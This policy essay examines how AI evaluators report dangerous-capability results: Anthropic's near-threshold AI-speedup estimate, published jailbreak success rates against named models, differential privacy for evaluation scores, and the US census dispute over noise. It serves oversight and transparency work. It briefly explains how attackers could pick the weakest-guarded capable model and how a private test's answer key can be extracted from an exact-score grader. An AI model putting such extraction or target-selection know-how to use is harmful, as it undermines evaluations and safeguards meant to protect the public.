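"Threshold not crossed" is the coarsest possible result, and it is most misleading when a model is very close to the threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds is AI doubling the pace of AI progress from what it was before AI began speeding it up. The public version of the August report acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2."

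METR read a private version of Anthropic's report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the central estimate in that version was an acceleration of just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

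The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it would have been equally consistent with an estimate of 1.3. If, for illustration, estimates like these have a standard error of 0.3, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is about 1% with an estimate of 1.3 and 46% with an estimate of 1.97. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower the 46%, but not to anything like 1%.

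Anthropic has a reasonable defence. It described the threshold as a potential early warning, not as the point where the danger arrives. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in use on July 15 were low, but disagreed with Anthropic in finding it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic also admitted publicly that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, as SiliconANGLE reported. So attentive readers had some warning, but they couldn't tell that the company's best estimate was almost exactly at the threshold.

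Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, later wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. That is a good reason not to publish a figure as precise as 1.97, but also a reason not to write "not yet 2", which implies that Anthropic could tell 1.97 from 2. A range such as 1.7 to 2.3 would have shown the uncertainty without giving away more detail. Secrecy doesn't seem to explain the wording either, since Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review and METR was still able to publish the figure.

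A result this close to a threshold can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's August 14 report covered events only up to July 15. By October, most of the METR team that studied the company thought its models were improving about twice as fast as before, a judgement based partly on evidence Anthropic redacted.

Readers could not have worked out the missing number from Anthropic's other statements. Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the company's autumn system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5. Even if both statements had described the same month, readers could only have narrowed the number to between 1.5 and 2, and the true estimate was at the top of that range.

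Developers could avoid the problem by using three categories: clearly below the threshold, too close to call, and clearly above it. When choosing safeguards, they would have to treat "too close to call" as if the model had crossed the threshold. Otherwise a company could keep reporting the middle category indefinitely.

### Exact scores for named models

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, does almost the opposite of what AISI did in 2024. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives exact scores for 78 named models but keeps the test questions private so that they stay out of training data. Many of the scores measure safeguards, not knowledge. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% on a test of how often a single jailbreak attempt gets the model to help with chemical weapons.

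Exact figures are more useful for attack success rates than for the 100-question test. In a public competition in November 2026, the share of attempts that got past a model's safeguards ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least resistant. If each attempt had an independent chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once 3% of the time against the first model and 70% of the time against the second. Reporting both rates as "under 15%" would have hidden this difference. If evaluators want bands for rare events, they should probably set each band's upper limit at several times its lower limit, such as 0.1% to 0.3%, 0.3% to 1%, and 1% to 3%.

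Gray Swan names the easiest model to break, but attackers could find this out by testing the models themselves, and they can't learn how to break a model from a percentage. A bad score also puts pressure on the developer to improve. The case against naming a model is stronger when anyone can download it, since the developer can't repair copies that people already have.

A poorly guarded model is of little use to an attacker if it isn't very capable. To pick a target, an attacker would need to combine Gray Swan's safeguard scores with another evaluator's measurements of the same models' capabilities. Evaluators who measure dangerous capabilities therefore have more reason to coarsen their results, or to withhold the models' names, when exact safeguard scores are already public.

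## Noise and differential privacy

An evaluator can also publish a score after adding a random number to it. Survey researchers have long used randomness in this way. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017) describes a technique from 1965 in which people randomize their own answers to an embarrassing question. For example, suppose 1,000 students are asked whether they have ever cheated in an exam. Each uses a random device that only they can see to decide whether to answer truthfully, which happens three times out of four, or lie. If 40% say yes, the researcher can work out that about 30% have cheated, because three quarters of those who cheated and one quarter of the others would say yes (22.5% + 17.5% = 40%). Nobody else can be sure whether a particular student cheated, since many who said yes never did.

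### The definition

Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith turned this kind of protection into a general definition in 2006, and it soon became known as differential privacy. It applies to any procedure M that takes a confidential dataset and publishes something partly random. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible publications,

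Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Under differential privacy, changing one record can't make any published result much more or less likely. The number ε (epsilon), called the privacy loss, sets the limit. In the exam survey, someone who cheated is three times as likely to answer yes as someone who didn't, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

The table shows what different values of ε mean for an attacker who knows every record except one and thinks some fact about that record is 50% likely.

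| ε | Largest change in the probability of a publication | Most confident the attacker can become |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 3 | 20 times | 95% |
| 5 | 148 times | 99% |

A smaller ε gives better protection but less accurate figures. There is no mathematical way to determine the right value, and Dwork (2011) calls the choice "a social question" in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*.

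Ordinary rounding doesn't satisfy differential privacy for any ε. If changing one record moves a total from 84 to 85, the total rounded to the nearest ten changes from 80 to 90, so the probability of publishing 90 goes from 0 to 1. Any procedure without randomness has this problem unless its output is the same for all data.

### How much noise to add

The Laplace mechanism is the standard way to meet the definition. The publisher first works out the figure's sensitivity, which is the most that changing one record could change it. The publisher then adds a random number from a Laplace distribution, whose density is

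p(y) = (1/2b) × e^(−|y|/b), with b = sensitivity/ε.

The curve peaks at zero and falls exponentially on both sides, and its scale, b, determines how widely it spreads. Shifting the curve sideways by the sensitivity changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, so the datasets D and D′ produce any given published figure with nearly the same probability.

Suppose a model answers 164 of 200 private test questions correctly, a score of 82%. Each question is worth half a percentage point, so the sensitivity is 0.5 points, and with ε = 1 the scale of the Laplace noise is also 0.5 points. Laplace noise falls within about three times its scale 95% of the time, so the published score would usually be within 1.5 points of the true one. The evaluator might publish 82.7%.

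Privacy losses add up over repeated releases. Two publications from the same data with losses of ε₁ and ε₂ have a combined loss of at most ε₁ + ε₂, even if the second depends on what the first revealed. Dwork and colleagues point out that many other natural definitions of privacy lack this property. Because of it, a publisher can set a limit on the total loss in advance, called a privacy budget, and stop publishing once the limit is reached. An evaluator who tests four models on the same 200 questions and wants a total loss of 1 can allow a loss of only 0.25 per model. The noise then has a scale of 2 points, and each published score is within about 6 points of the true score 95% of the time.

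Anyone can round or chart a noisy score without further privacy loss. But an evaluator who adds fresh noise to the same score each time it appears will eventually reveal it. The average of 100 noisy versions of the 82% score would usually be within 0.15 points of the true value, and the total privacy loss would be 100. Drawing the noise once and publishing the same noisy score everywhere is safer.

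### Too many accurate answers

Adding a little noise to each figure isn't enough if there are a lot of figures. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, proved this for a database in which each person has a secret yes or no. The attacker can ask how many people in any chosen group have a yes, and gets a slightly wrong answer. If no answer is off by more than E, an attacker who asks about every possible group can recover all but at most 4E of the secrets. With 200 people and errors of up to 10, the attacker can recover at least 160 secrets.

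The attacker looks for any list of 200 yeses and noes that fits all the answers. Such a list can be wrong about at most 40 people. If it were wrong about more, over 20 of the mistakes would go the same way, for example people with a yes whom the list marks as no. One of the attacker's questions was about exactly that group. The group's true count is above 20 and the list's count is zero, so no answer could be within 10 of both, and the attacker would already have rejected the list.

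Nobody could ask about all 2^200 groups, but Dinur and Nissim also found a practical version of the attack that needs only a number of random questions proportional to n. It works if the errors are well below the square root of n. For 10,000 people, the square root is 100, so an attacker could recover most of the secrets from answers accurate to much better than 1% of the total. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020), in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, caution that noise large enough to defeat this attack may still not protect people. For example, an agency could defeat it by answering every question from a random half of the records, but the answers could then reveal everything about that half.

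The US Census Bureau's reconstruction experiments on its own published figures later persuaded it to use differential privacy for the 2020 census.

An evaluation report with a few dozen scores contains far too few figures for an attack like this. A website that automatically marks answers to a private test is more exposed. If the test has 200 yes-or-no questions and the site returns exact scores, someone can answer yes to every question, then change one answer at a time and see whether the score goes up or down. After 201 submissions they have the whole answer key, which may be the most dangerous part of the test.

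### Why a hazardous score gets through

The published score of 82.7% protects each question's result well. An attacker who knew the other 199 results, and was 50% sure that the model had got the last one right, could become at most 73% sure after seeing the score. But anyone who reads the score learns that the model is good at the task. With only 200 questions, chance gives the score a margin of error of about 5.3 points, and the noise raises this to about 5.5.

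A reader who knew nothing beforehand might now think the model had about an 82% chance of getting any particular question right. The reader would have reached nearly the same conclusion from the other 199 questions, so this is not the bigger leak it appears to be next to the 73%. Differential privacy allows this kind of inference by design.

In Dwork's version of their standard example, a study finds that smoking causes cancer, and the insurance premiums of a smoker called Mary go up. The finding has harmed Mary, but her premiums would have risen even if she had stayed out of the study. The finding may also help her, if it persuades her to quit. Differential privacy protects Mary only from harm caused by her taking part. Ten experts, including three of the four researchers who wrote the 2006 paper, defended this choice in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines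 and colleagues, 2021). To count such inferences as breaches, they wrote, "is to define science to be a privacy attack."

Differential privacy limits the effect of any one record on what an evaluator publishes, so it doesn't hide findings that rest on many records, such as "smoking causes cancer" or "this model can do stage A". If two datasets differ in one record, the probability of any published result can change by a factor of at most e^ε. If they differ in k records, that limit grows to e^(kε). On a 200-question test, a capable model that scores 82% and a weak one that scores 22% must differ on at least 120 questions. With ε = 1, the limit is then e^120, which is too large to provide any protection.

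The evaluator could try to hide the difference by reducing ε. To bring the limit for these two models down to e, ε would have to be 1/120, which would give the noise a scale of 60 points. The published score would then be within 180 points of the true score 95% of the time, making it almost useless when scores run from 0 to 100. Dwork and colleagues make the general point that no statistic about the data can be useful if ε is much smaller than one divided by the number of records.

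A better method would not avoid this problem completely. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they couldn't learn without it. In *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, Dwork and Naor (2010) proved that no publication can guarantee this and still be useful. For example, if a database gives the average height of Lithuanian women, someone who knows that the broadcaster Terry Gross is two inches shorter than that average can work out her height, even if she isn't in the database.

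### Making the aggregate the secret

Some definitions of privacy can protect an aggregate fact, but they have to count everything a reader learns from the publication. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) objects to measuring privacy by comparing a reader's beliefs before and after a release, because learning general knowledge, such as the link between smoking and cancer, would then count as a violation. That is a good objection for a census, but an evaluator who fears that general knowledge about a model is dangerous needs this comparison.

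Pufferfish, a framework that Kifer and Machanavajjhala introduced in 2014, lets the publisher choose what to protect. According to *Privacy Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Population Processes* (2024), the publisher has to specify three things: a set of possible secrets, the pairs of secrets that an adversary must not be able to tell apart, and a class of probability distributions that could plausibly have produced the data. For every pair of secrets s₁ and s₂, every distribution θ in the class and every possible publication w, the procedure must satisfy

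Pr[M(X) = w | s₁, θ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(X) = w | s₂, θ],

and the same with s₁ and s₂ exchanged. Here X is the dataset, which is itself random. Differential privacy is a special case, as *Pufferfish Privacy* (2022) explains. In another special case, called attribute privacy, the secret is a property of the whole dataset, such as its average.

An evaluator could therefore choose the pair "the model's score is at least 60%" and "the model's score is below 60%". With ε = 0.1, a reader who initially thought the two equally likely would end up between 47.5% and 52.5% sure that the model had reached 60%. This would keep the result from an attacker, but a customer or a government official reading the same report would learn equally little. Dwork notes that in data analysis the analyst and the adversary are the same party, and the same is true of people who read a public report. Readers learn even less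 as the publisher protects more secrets. *Multi-user Pufferfish Privacy* (2025) warns that making almost all possible statistics hard to tell apart can severely damage the data's usefulness.

Pufferfish is more promising when the secret is different from what readers need to know. In the earlier four-stage example, an evaluator might want to hide which stage was the bottleneck but publish the 28% chance of completing the whole project. If every stage is equally likely to be the bottleneck whatever the overall chance is, publishing that chance reveals nothing about which one it is. But the guarantee holds only for readers whose beliefs fit the evaluator's assumptions. An attacker who already knows that three of the stages are easy can still work out the fourth.

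Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing*, address more directly how companies can share data without revealing some overall fact about it. A cloud provider, for example, might publish records of how its computers perform but keep secret what share of them are of each type. Adding noise that averages zero doesn't help much, since it leaves the expected average unchanged. Lin and colleagues measure privacy by the chance that an attacker can guess the secret to within a chosen tolerance, and distortion by how far the released data differ from the real data in the worst case.

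Lin and colleagues' method is a form of coarsening. The company divides the possible values of the secret into bins and adjusts the data so that the released value is the same for every secret in a bin. They prove a lower limit on the distortion that any method must cause. In the cases they analyse, their method usually causes no more than about three times that limit if the bins are small.

Rounding scores into wider bins makes them harder to guess but also makes the published average less accurate. Suppose that before publication, readers think any average score from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and the evaluator wants to limit an attacker to a 25% chance of guessing the score to within 5 points. An attacker who guesses the middle of a bin will be close enough for any score in a 10-point range, so the bins have to be 40 points wide. The published average can then be wrong by up to 20 points.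 Reducing the attacker's chance to 12.5% would take 80-point bins, with errors of up to 40 points.

The cloud provider's customers may not mind this, because they care about performance, not the number of computers of each type. But readers of a capability report usually want to know the average score. Hiding it well enough to matter makes the report uninformative about the model's capability, although other parts, such as how scores varied with participants' experience, might still be useful.

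### Where differential privacy fits

Participants in uplift trials are the closest match to the people in a census. In the invented trial with forty volunteers, 17 of 20 succeeded with the model and 3 of 20 without it. Changing one volunteer's result changes one of these counts by one, so with ε = 1 the noise would have a scale of one person, and each count would usually be within three of the truth. The large difference between the two groups would still be clear. In the bicycle trial, where 18 of 30 succeeded with the model and 12 of 30 without it, the noise could noticeably shrink or enlarge the gap.

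Publishing many facts about a small group is much harder. If the evaluators published counts for 50 yes-or-no facts about each of the forty volunteers, they would have to add noise with a scale of 50 people to every count to keep the total privacy loss at 1. That scale is larger than the number of volunteers. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2013) describes a similar difficulty in genetic studies, which may take up to a million measurements from each member of a fairly small group. For a small uplift trial, leaving out ages, occupations and other unneeded details is probably an easier way to protect volunteers.

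Usage logs suit differential privacy better because they cover so many people. If 12,400 of a developer's million users asked for help with some topic, the developer could add noise with a scale of one and publish 12,402. The error would matter even less with more users, since the noise for a count doesn't grow with the size of the database. If the developer counted messages instead of users, it would have to limit how many it counts from each user, because one person might send thousands. Desfontaines calls this contribution bounding in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*. With a limit of 20 messages per user, the noise would need a scale of 20. Lin and Slavković cite Apple and Google as already using differential privacy on a large scale.

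A third use is to keep a private test reliable when developers use it repeatedly. Random guessing can look like skill if someone tries often enough. On a test with 200 yes-or-no questions, the best of 1,000 random answer sheets would typically score about 61%. Similarly, a developer that submits many versions of a model and reports only the best score will tend to overstate the model's ability. The problem gets worse if the developer uses each score to decide what to change next, because new versions gradually adapt to the test's particular questions.

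Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) propose a solution called the reusable holdout in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. The developer has a practice set of questions, and the evaluator keeps a similar set private. When the developer submits a model, a program called Thresholdout compares its scores on the two sets. If the scores are close, the program confirms only that, and the developer can rely on the practice score. If they are far apart, which suggests that the model has adapted to the practice questions, the program returns the private-set score with noise added. Most answers therefore reveal very little about the private questions.

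The number of checks the program can safely perform grows exponentially with the size of the private set, as long as the scores don't diverge too often. The guarantees are probably weak for a test with only 200 questions. A realistic practice set for a dangerous capability would also itself be dangerous. The method therefore suits a developer and an evaluator who already share material in confidence better than it suits a public website.

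### Telling readers about the noise

Noise in a safety report could be acceptable if readers know how large it is. Lin and Slavković argue that privacy protection is one more source of uncertainty that analysts have to include in their calculations. A reader who knows that the evaluator added Laplace noise with a scale of 0.5 points can still use the result by widening the margin of error slightly. Publishing the scale doesn't weaken the protection, because the guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows exactly how the evaluator generated the noise.

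Even when a developer discloses that it added noise, the noise can put the published score on the wrong side of the developer's limit. If a model's true score is 60.4% and the limit is 60%, noise with a scale of 0.5 points has a 22% chance of pushing the published score below the limit. The developer should base its safeguards on the true score and tell readers which side of the limit it was on, even though this reveals slightly more than the noisy score alone. A developer could also keep drawing random numbers until it got a score it liked. To prevent this, an outside body could draw the number once.

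For a single headline score, though, adding noise has little advantage over publishing a range. A range is easier to understand, and readers don't have to trust anyone to draw a random number fairly.

Undisclosed noise is much worse because it is deceptive. Readers can see a gap in a table, and a range of 80% to 89% is vague but true. An evaluator who measures 82% and publishes 82.7% as the measured score is making a false statement. The harm from an error that small may be negligible, but readers couldn't tell it from a 15-point error that made an alarming score look reassuring. The larger error might also break California's law against materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

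Noise secretly added to scores, if large enough to mislead attackers, would also mislead the officials and customers who rely on the report to decide whether the model is safe to use. If readers discovered even one case, they would have reason to doubt every other score the evaluator had published.

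## The dispute over noise in the United States census

From 1990 to 2010, the US Census Bureau distorted its published figures by swapping some households' records. It didn't disclose how many it swapped, and few people complained. For the 2020 census, it added random numbers to the figures and explained how, and it faced a lawsuit before the detailed figures came out. In June 2026, the government banned noise from the Bureau's statistics.

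The Bureau alters figures because Title 13 of the US Code forbids it to publish data that would identify what a particular person or business reported. The law doesn't specify how certain a reader must be of an answer before the data counts as identifying. Hawes, Brassell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Principled Framework for Disclosure Avoidance*, note that letting someone work out an answer with certainty would clearly be a breach. They see no objective way to decide whether 99%, 95% or 50% certainty would also be one, so officials have to choose a threshold.

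### Swapping households

Suppose a census block, the smallest area for which the Census Bureau publishes figures, contains one Asian American household. Quinterno explains in *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities* how the Bureau could swap it with a household in the next block that is identical except for race. The swap makes the tables for both blocks wrong about race but doesn't change the number of residents, their ages, or the town's totals. A reader who finds an Asian American household in the second block's tables can't be sure that it lives there.

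Swapping was the Bureau's main protection for the censuses of 1990, 2000 and 2010. The Bureau kept the share of swapped households secret, so researchers could not account for the error, and many treated the figures as exact.

*It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census confidentiality, finds no documented case of an outsider using census data to reveal an identified person's answers. This is reassuring but not conclusive, since anyone who did so might have had good reason to keep quiet.

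### The reconstruction experiments

In 2018 Bureau researchers tried to reconstruct individual answers from the published 2010 tables. Suppose, for example, that a block has three residents, and the tables give their average age as 30, their median age as 24 and the youngest resident's age as 4. The three ages must add up to 90, so the oldest resident is 62. If another table shows that the only Black resident is over 60, readers can work out that person's exact age and race, but not their name.

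The real tables gave the researchers much more data. *Anonymization*, a review of such attacks, reports that the Bureau had released over 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, nearly 500 for every resident, and that the experiment used 6 billion of them. For each block, the researchers looked for a list of people, with their sex, age, race and ethnicity, that fitted the tables. They then compared these lists with the Bureau's confidential records. *Equitable differential privacy* reports that about 46% of the population matched exactly, and 71% matched when ages could differ by a year.

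None of the reconstructed records had names. To add them, an attacker would need another file that listed people's names and addresses along with details such as age and sex. In the worst case the Bureau considered, this file was as accurate as the census itself. *Shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021) reports that the attacker would then have attached names to 238 million records, correctly for roughly 180 million, or 58% of the population. John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, called the results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming." About one name in four would have been wrong, and an outside attacker, unlike the Bureau, could not have checked the names against the confidential records.

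The demographer Steven Ruggles and his co-author Van Riper objected that the Bureau had not worked out how many matches to expect by chance. They compared this to running a clinical trial without a control group. Their simulation suggested that chance could explain most of the matches.

Chance could produce so many matches. Suppose there are 150 equally common combinations of age and sex, and someone guesses one at random for a block of 100 people. The guess will fit at least one resident 49% of the time. If everyone on the block has the same race and ethnicity, the guesser can get those right too, without detailed tables. In a block of 20 people, the guess would fit someone only about one time in eight.

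*A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* makes a similar objection about race and ethnicity. Anyone can guess that a person belongs to their block's majority group, and the Bureau arguably intends its tables to allow this. Hawes and colleagues agree that such inferences are not breaches. In 2020, for example, a guess that a random resident of Maine was non-Hispanic White would have been right nine times out of ten.

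Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, raised a different objection, that many lists of people can fit the same tables and each would lead an attacker to attach different names to the records. The Bureau had relied on one list without showing that it was the only one possible. This objection is weaker where the tables are detailed enough to allow only one list, as in the block with three residents.

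The Bureau's fullest response to its critics is *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023), which looks at what an attacker could learn about a person only because that person had answered the census. If 95 of a block's 100 residents are white, guessing that everyone is white will be wrong for the other five. An attacker who correctly infers the race of those five must have learned it from their census answers. The paper found that an attacker could infer some people's race and ethnicity in this way with high confidence, and that swapping had not protected them well enough.

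The critics seem right that the 58% is hard to interpret without a comparison. But the law protects each respondent, including the few who differ from their neighbours, so the Bureau could not ignore the problem just because most matches were easy to guess.

### The 2020 system

For the 2020 census, the Bureau replaced swapping with a system based on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can affect what an agency publishes. The Bureau added random numbers to its tables at six levels: nation, state, county, tract, block group and block.

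The Bureau made an exception for each state's total population, which determines its seats in Congress and its votes in the Electoral College. It published these totals exactly as counted. An exact total doesn't satisfy differential privacy, but for a state with millions of people it reveals almost nothing about any one person.

Small places lost the most accuracy. *Impacts of census differential privacy for small-area disease mapping* points out that the Bureau added the same amount of noise to small and large counts at each level, so the relative error was larger for small counts. An error of five people is 0.01% of a county of 50,000 but 25% of a block of 20. A population error that large could make a neighbourhood's disease rate look high when it isn't.

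When the Bureau's researchers applied the new system to the 2010 data, it greatly reduced the number of records an attacker could match to a name. They also found that the resulting statistics were accurate enough for their intended uses, but many users of the data disagreed.

### Critics and defenders

Critics mainly worried about redistricting, in which states use block-level figures to draw voting districts of nearly equal population. According to *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), an NPR report published by Connecticut Public, early tests of the new system made many users fear that the figures would be unusable.

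Republican officials in Alabama sued the Bureau in 2021 to stop it from using the system. The plaintiffs' *Notice of Evidentiary Submission* (2021) includes the Bureau's own papers and presentations about its new methods as exhibits, so the Bureau's openness had given its opponents evidence. The case was eventually dropped, and states across the country drew their maps with the noisy figures.

America First Legal, a group co-founded by President Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, sued in 2025 to force the Bureau to release new 2020 results, even though the state totals contained no noise. A court ruled that the group had sued too late. The group filed again, and its challenge to another of the Bureau's statistical techniques continues.

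Defenders of the 2020 system reply that the older figures were distorted too, but in a way that users couldn't see or measure. Desfontaines, a privacy researcher, concedes that the figures became less accurate in 2020. He argues that the Bureau chose differential privacy because it kept the data more useful than the other options that stopped the reconstruction attack. He says people were angry partly because they could no longer ignore the errors. He adds that some users, including political operatives who wanted to draw districts that favoured their side, had been reconstructing records themselves.

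Outsiders can't easily determine how much accuracy was lost, because they have never seen the 2010 records from before swapping. Bailie, Gong and Meng (2026), in *A refreshment stirred, not shaken*, at least describe the two approaches in the same terms, using the framework of differential privacy to analyze both the 2020 system and a swapping method that resembles the one from 2010.

The Bureau still preferred noise in 2025. Its *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* describes how a working group compared ten methods for protecting the population counts of blocks, including suppression, rounding, synthetic data and three kinds of swapping. The group judged them on seven principles, such as whether the Bureau could measure the remaining risk and be open about the method. It chose noise with a mathematical guarantee, and the Bureau decided to keep the state totals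 exact again. The page is now marked as out of date.

### The order of June 2026

On June 4, 2026, the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, issued Department Administrative Order 216-26, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026). The order took effect immediately, without a public comment period, and also covers the Bureau of Economic Analysis.

The order sorts methods into coarsening, suppression and noise infusion, which it defines as adding random values to certain entries in a dataset. Coarsening is the preferred method for every product. Suppression is a last resort for cases where the law prohibits coarsening or coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usability. The agencies may not use noise. The order also states that it doesn't override any other law, so Title 13 still applies.

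The Bureau then had to decide what counted as noise. It included swapping, so the order rules out both the 2020 system and the method used before it. It also included synthetic data when that is the final protection applied to a published product.

The Bureau still allows probabilistic rounding for some products, though not for the 2030 census. With this method, a count of 4 might have a 40% chance of becoming 10 and a 60% chance of becoming 0, so that the published figures are right on average. A reader would find it hard to tell this rounding from noise.

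Commerce Department spokesperson Kristen Eichamer told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the department's products, but didn't respond when asked for examples. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* gave a similar reason, that noise had led to concerns about accuracy and trust. The Bureau's leaders defended the order on August 2 at a statistics conference in Boston. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) reports one of the better arguments for the order, that users can see and allow for coarsening and suppression more easily than noise.

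This is true of a single figure, since readers can't tell a noisy count of 23 from an exact one. But an agency can tell users how large the noise is likely to be, so they can still use noisy counts in calculations, which they can't do with blank cells.

Coarse figures are not always more accurate, either. Suppose a mapmaker adds up the populations of 50 hamlets with four residents each. If the Bureau rounds each count to the nearest ten, every hamlet becomes 0 and so does the total. If it adds Laplace noise with a scale of 2 to each count, the errors mostly cancel, and the total will usually be within about 40 of the true 200. Rounding to the nearest two would give exactly 200, but it would protect residents less. Hawes and colleagues warn against comparing methods at unequal levels of protection, such as strict suppression with very light rounding. They want agencies to choose a method separately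 from the level of protection.

Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026) write in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* that officials at the conference offered anecdotes but no solid research to support the order. Some critics suspect a political motive. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* notes that conservative groups had long campaigned against the Bureau's methods, though officials denied that the order had political aims. Jarosz and colleagues also point to leaked plans for the 2030 census that cite the order as grounds for dropping questions on race, ethnicity and sexual orientation.

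The Association of Public Data Users (APDU) notes in *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) that even some critics of the 2020 system are deeply concerned about the ban.

### Effects by December 2026

The American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Bureau, was the first major product affected. Its one-year estimates normally come out in mid-September, but on August 4 the Bureau postponed them indefinitely. In a letter to the Secretary of Commerce, the Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, called the delay a direct result of the order.

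The Census Bureau (2026) later set October 29 as the new release date for these estimates, which cover areas with at least 65,000 residents, and for a simpler set covering areas with at least 20,000. It issued its press kit, *2025 American Community Survey 1-year Estimates* (2026), that day, about six weeks later than usual.

The five-year estimates, which cover places of every size, normally appear in December. In a statement on December 4, the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working to release them in January 2027. It gave no exact date and no reason for the delay. The estimates will combine four years of data protected by the old methods with one year protected by the new ones.

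| Product | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| American Community Survey, one-year | Out on October 29, about six weeks late |
| American Community Survey, five-year | Planned for January 2027; the 2029 edition will be the first without any noise |
| 2030 census | New methods under study, with trial data due in mid-2027 |
| County Business Patterns | Bureau looking for an alternative to noise |
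| Job statistics built on state insurance records | Noise continues for now, because agreements with about a dozen states require it |
| Main economic indicators | Little change, since most already use suppression |

The larger losses are probably still to come. Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) cites a Bureau simulation for one set of job statistics, the Quarterly Workforce Indicators. The simulation showed that without noise, the Bureau could publish only 10% of the current figures.

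Redistricting may also suffer. Officials said in August that the last redistricting file without noise dated from 1980. It had less detail on race, no counts of people old enough to vote, and block-level figures for only some areas. Abowd, who has left the Bureau, expects most political mapmakers to find such data unusable. Critics of the 2020 system wanted more accurate figures for small areas, but the Bureau may now publish no figures for many of them.

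Accounts of the August session differ on how much the Bureau will stop publishing. Hart reports that the Bureau's leaders said they were not discontinuing any products. Talking Points Memo, relying on attendees' notes, reports that whole datasets would disappear. Both could be roughly right if a product keeps its name but loses many of its tables. Rural areas could lose the most, such as those in Kansas, where APDU counts 33 counties with fewer than 4,000 residents.

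### Lessons for evaluation reports

The census dispute applies to AI evaluation only by analogy. Census law protects the people who answered the questions and limits what officials may publish. Most AI evaluators try to protect the public from people who might misuse a result, and they largely set their own rules.

The census dispute shows that the amount of protection is a policy choice. Michael Hawes, the Bureau statistician who chaired the August session, said that "finding that optimal balance is inherently a policy decision." Hart gave the example of ε, the number that sets the strength of differential privacy. Bureau staff had long presented the choice of ε as technical, although it means deciding how much risk to accept. By analogy, an evaluator's scientists might estimate that publishing an elicitation method would save an attacker a month of work, but they cannot calculate whether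 a month is too much.

Several people at the session accepted that officials could prioritize accuracy, but thought experts should choose the method. An evaluator could divide the work in the same way, with managers deciding how much risk to accept and specialists deciding whether a range or a redaction would keep the risk within that limit.

The analogy is weaker on the question of who decides what to withhold. Bureau officials have a legal duty to publish useful statistics and a duty to protect respondents. A developer's duties to publish are much weaker, and the managers who decide how much to withhold may also be deciding how much embarrassing information to release. A developer therefore has more reason than the Bureau to state who made the decision and what they considered, and to include someone without a stake in the product.

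Visible distortion also seems to provoke more anger than hidden distortion. The Bureau swapped records in three censuses with little protest, but was sued when it used a method whose errors people could measure. Similarly, a developer that marks every redaction in its report may attract more criticism than one that leaves the same facts out of a summary without saying so.

The census is not a clean test of this, because the 2020 figures were also less accurate for small areas, and people had reason to be angry about that. It also would not justify hiding distortion in an evaluation report. The Bureau kept the details of swapping secret to meet a legal duty to respondents, and nobody outside could check its figures against the original forms. A developer that secretly altered a score would have no such duty, and other people could test the same model and notice that the score was wrong. It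 is probably better to explain a method before using it and show how much it changes the results, while expecting some complaints anyway.

The order banned noise but left Title 13 in place, so the Bureau must still protect confidentiality and now has to do so by publishing less detail. Similarly, a rule against redacting model reports might lead developers to write vaguer reports that contain nothing to redact.

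The effect on evaluators would be harder to predict, though. The Bureau can't respond to the ban by publishing confidential answers, because that would be illegal. An evaluator who couldn't redact a hazardous passage might publish it, rewrite it in general terms, or not run the test at all. The harm from a ban also depends on which method it covers. The Bureau relied on noise to publish billions of small counts, whereas an evaluator with one headline score has little need for it.

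When publishers release less detail to the public, they tend to offer more through restricted access. Officials expect researchers who need detailed census data to rely more on secure research centres, where they can work with confidential records under strict conditions. APDU objects that this is expensive and that small rural communities often have neither a centre nearby nor staff to send to one. By analogy, developers that publish less about dangerous capabilities are likely to show more to government institutes and selected reviewers, while universities and smaller safety groups see less.

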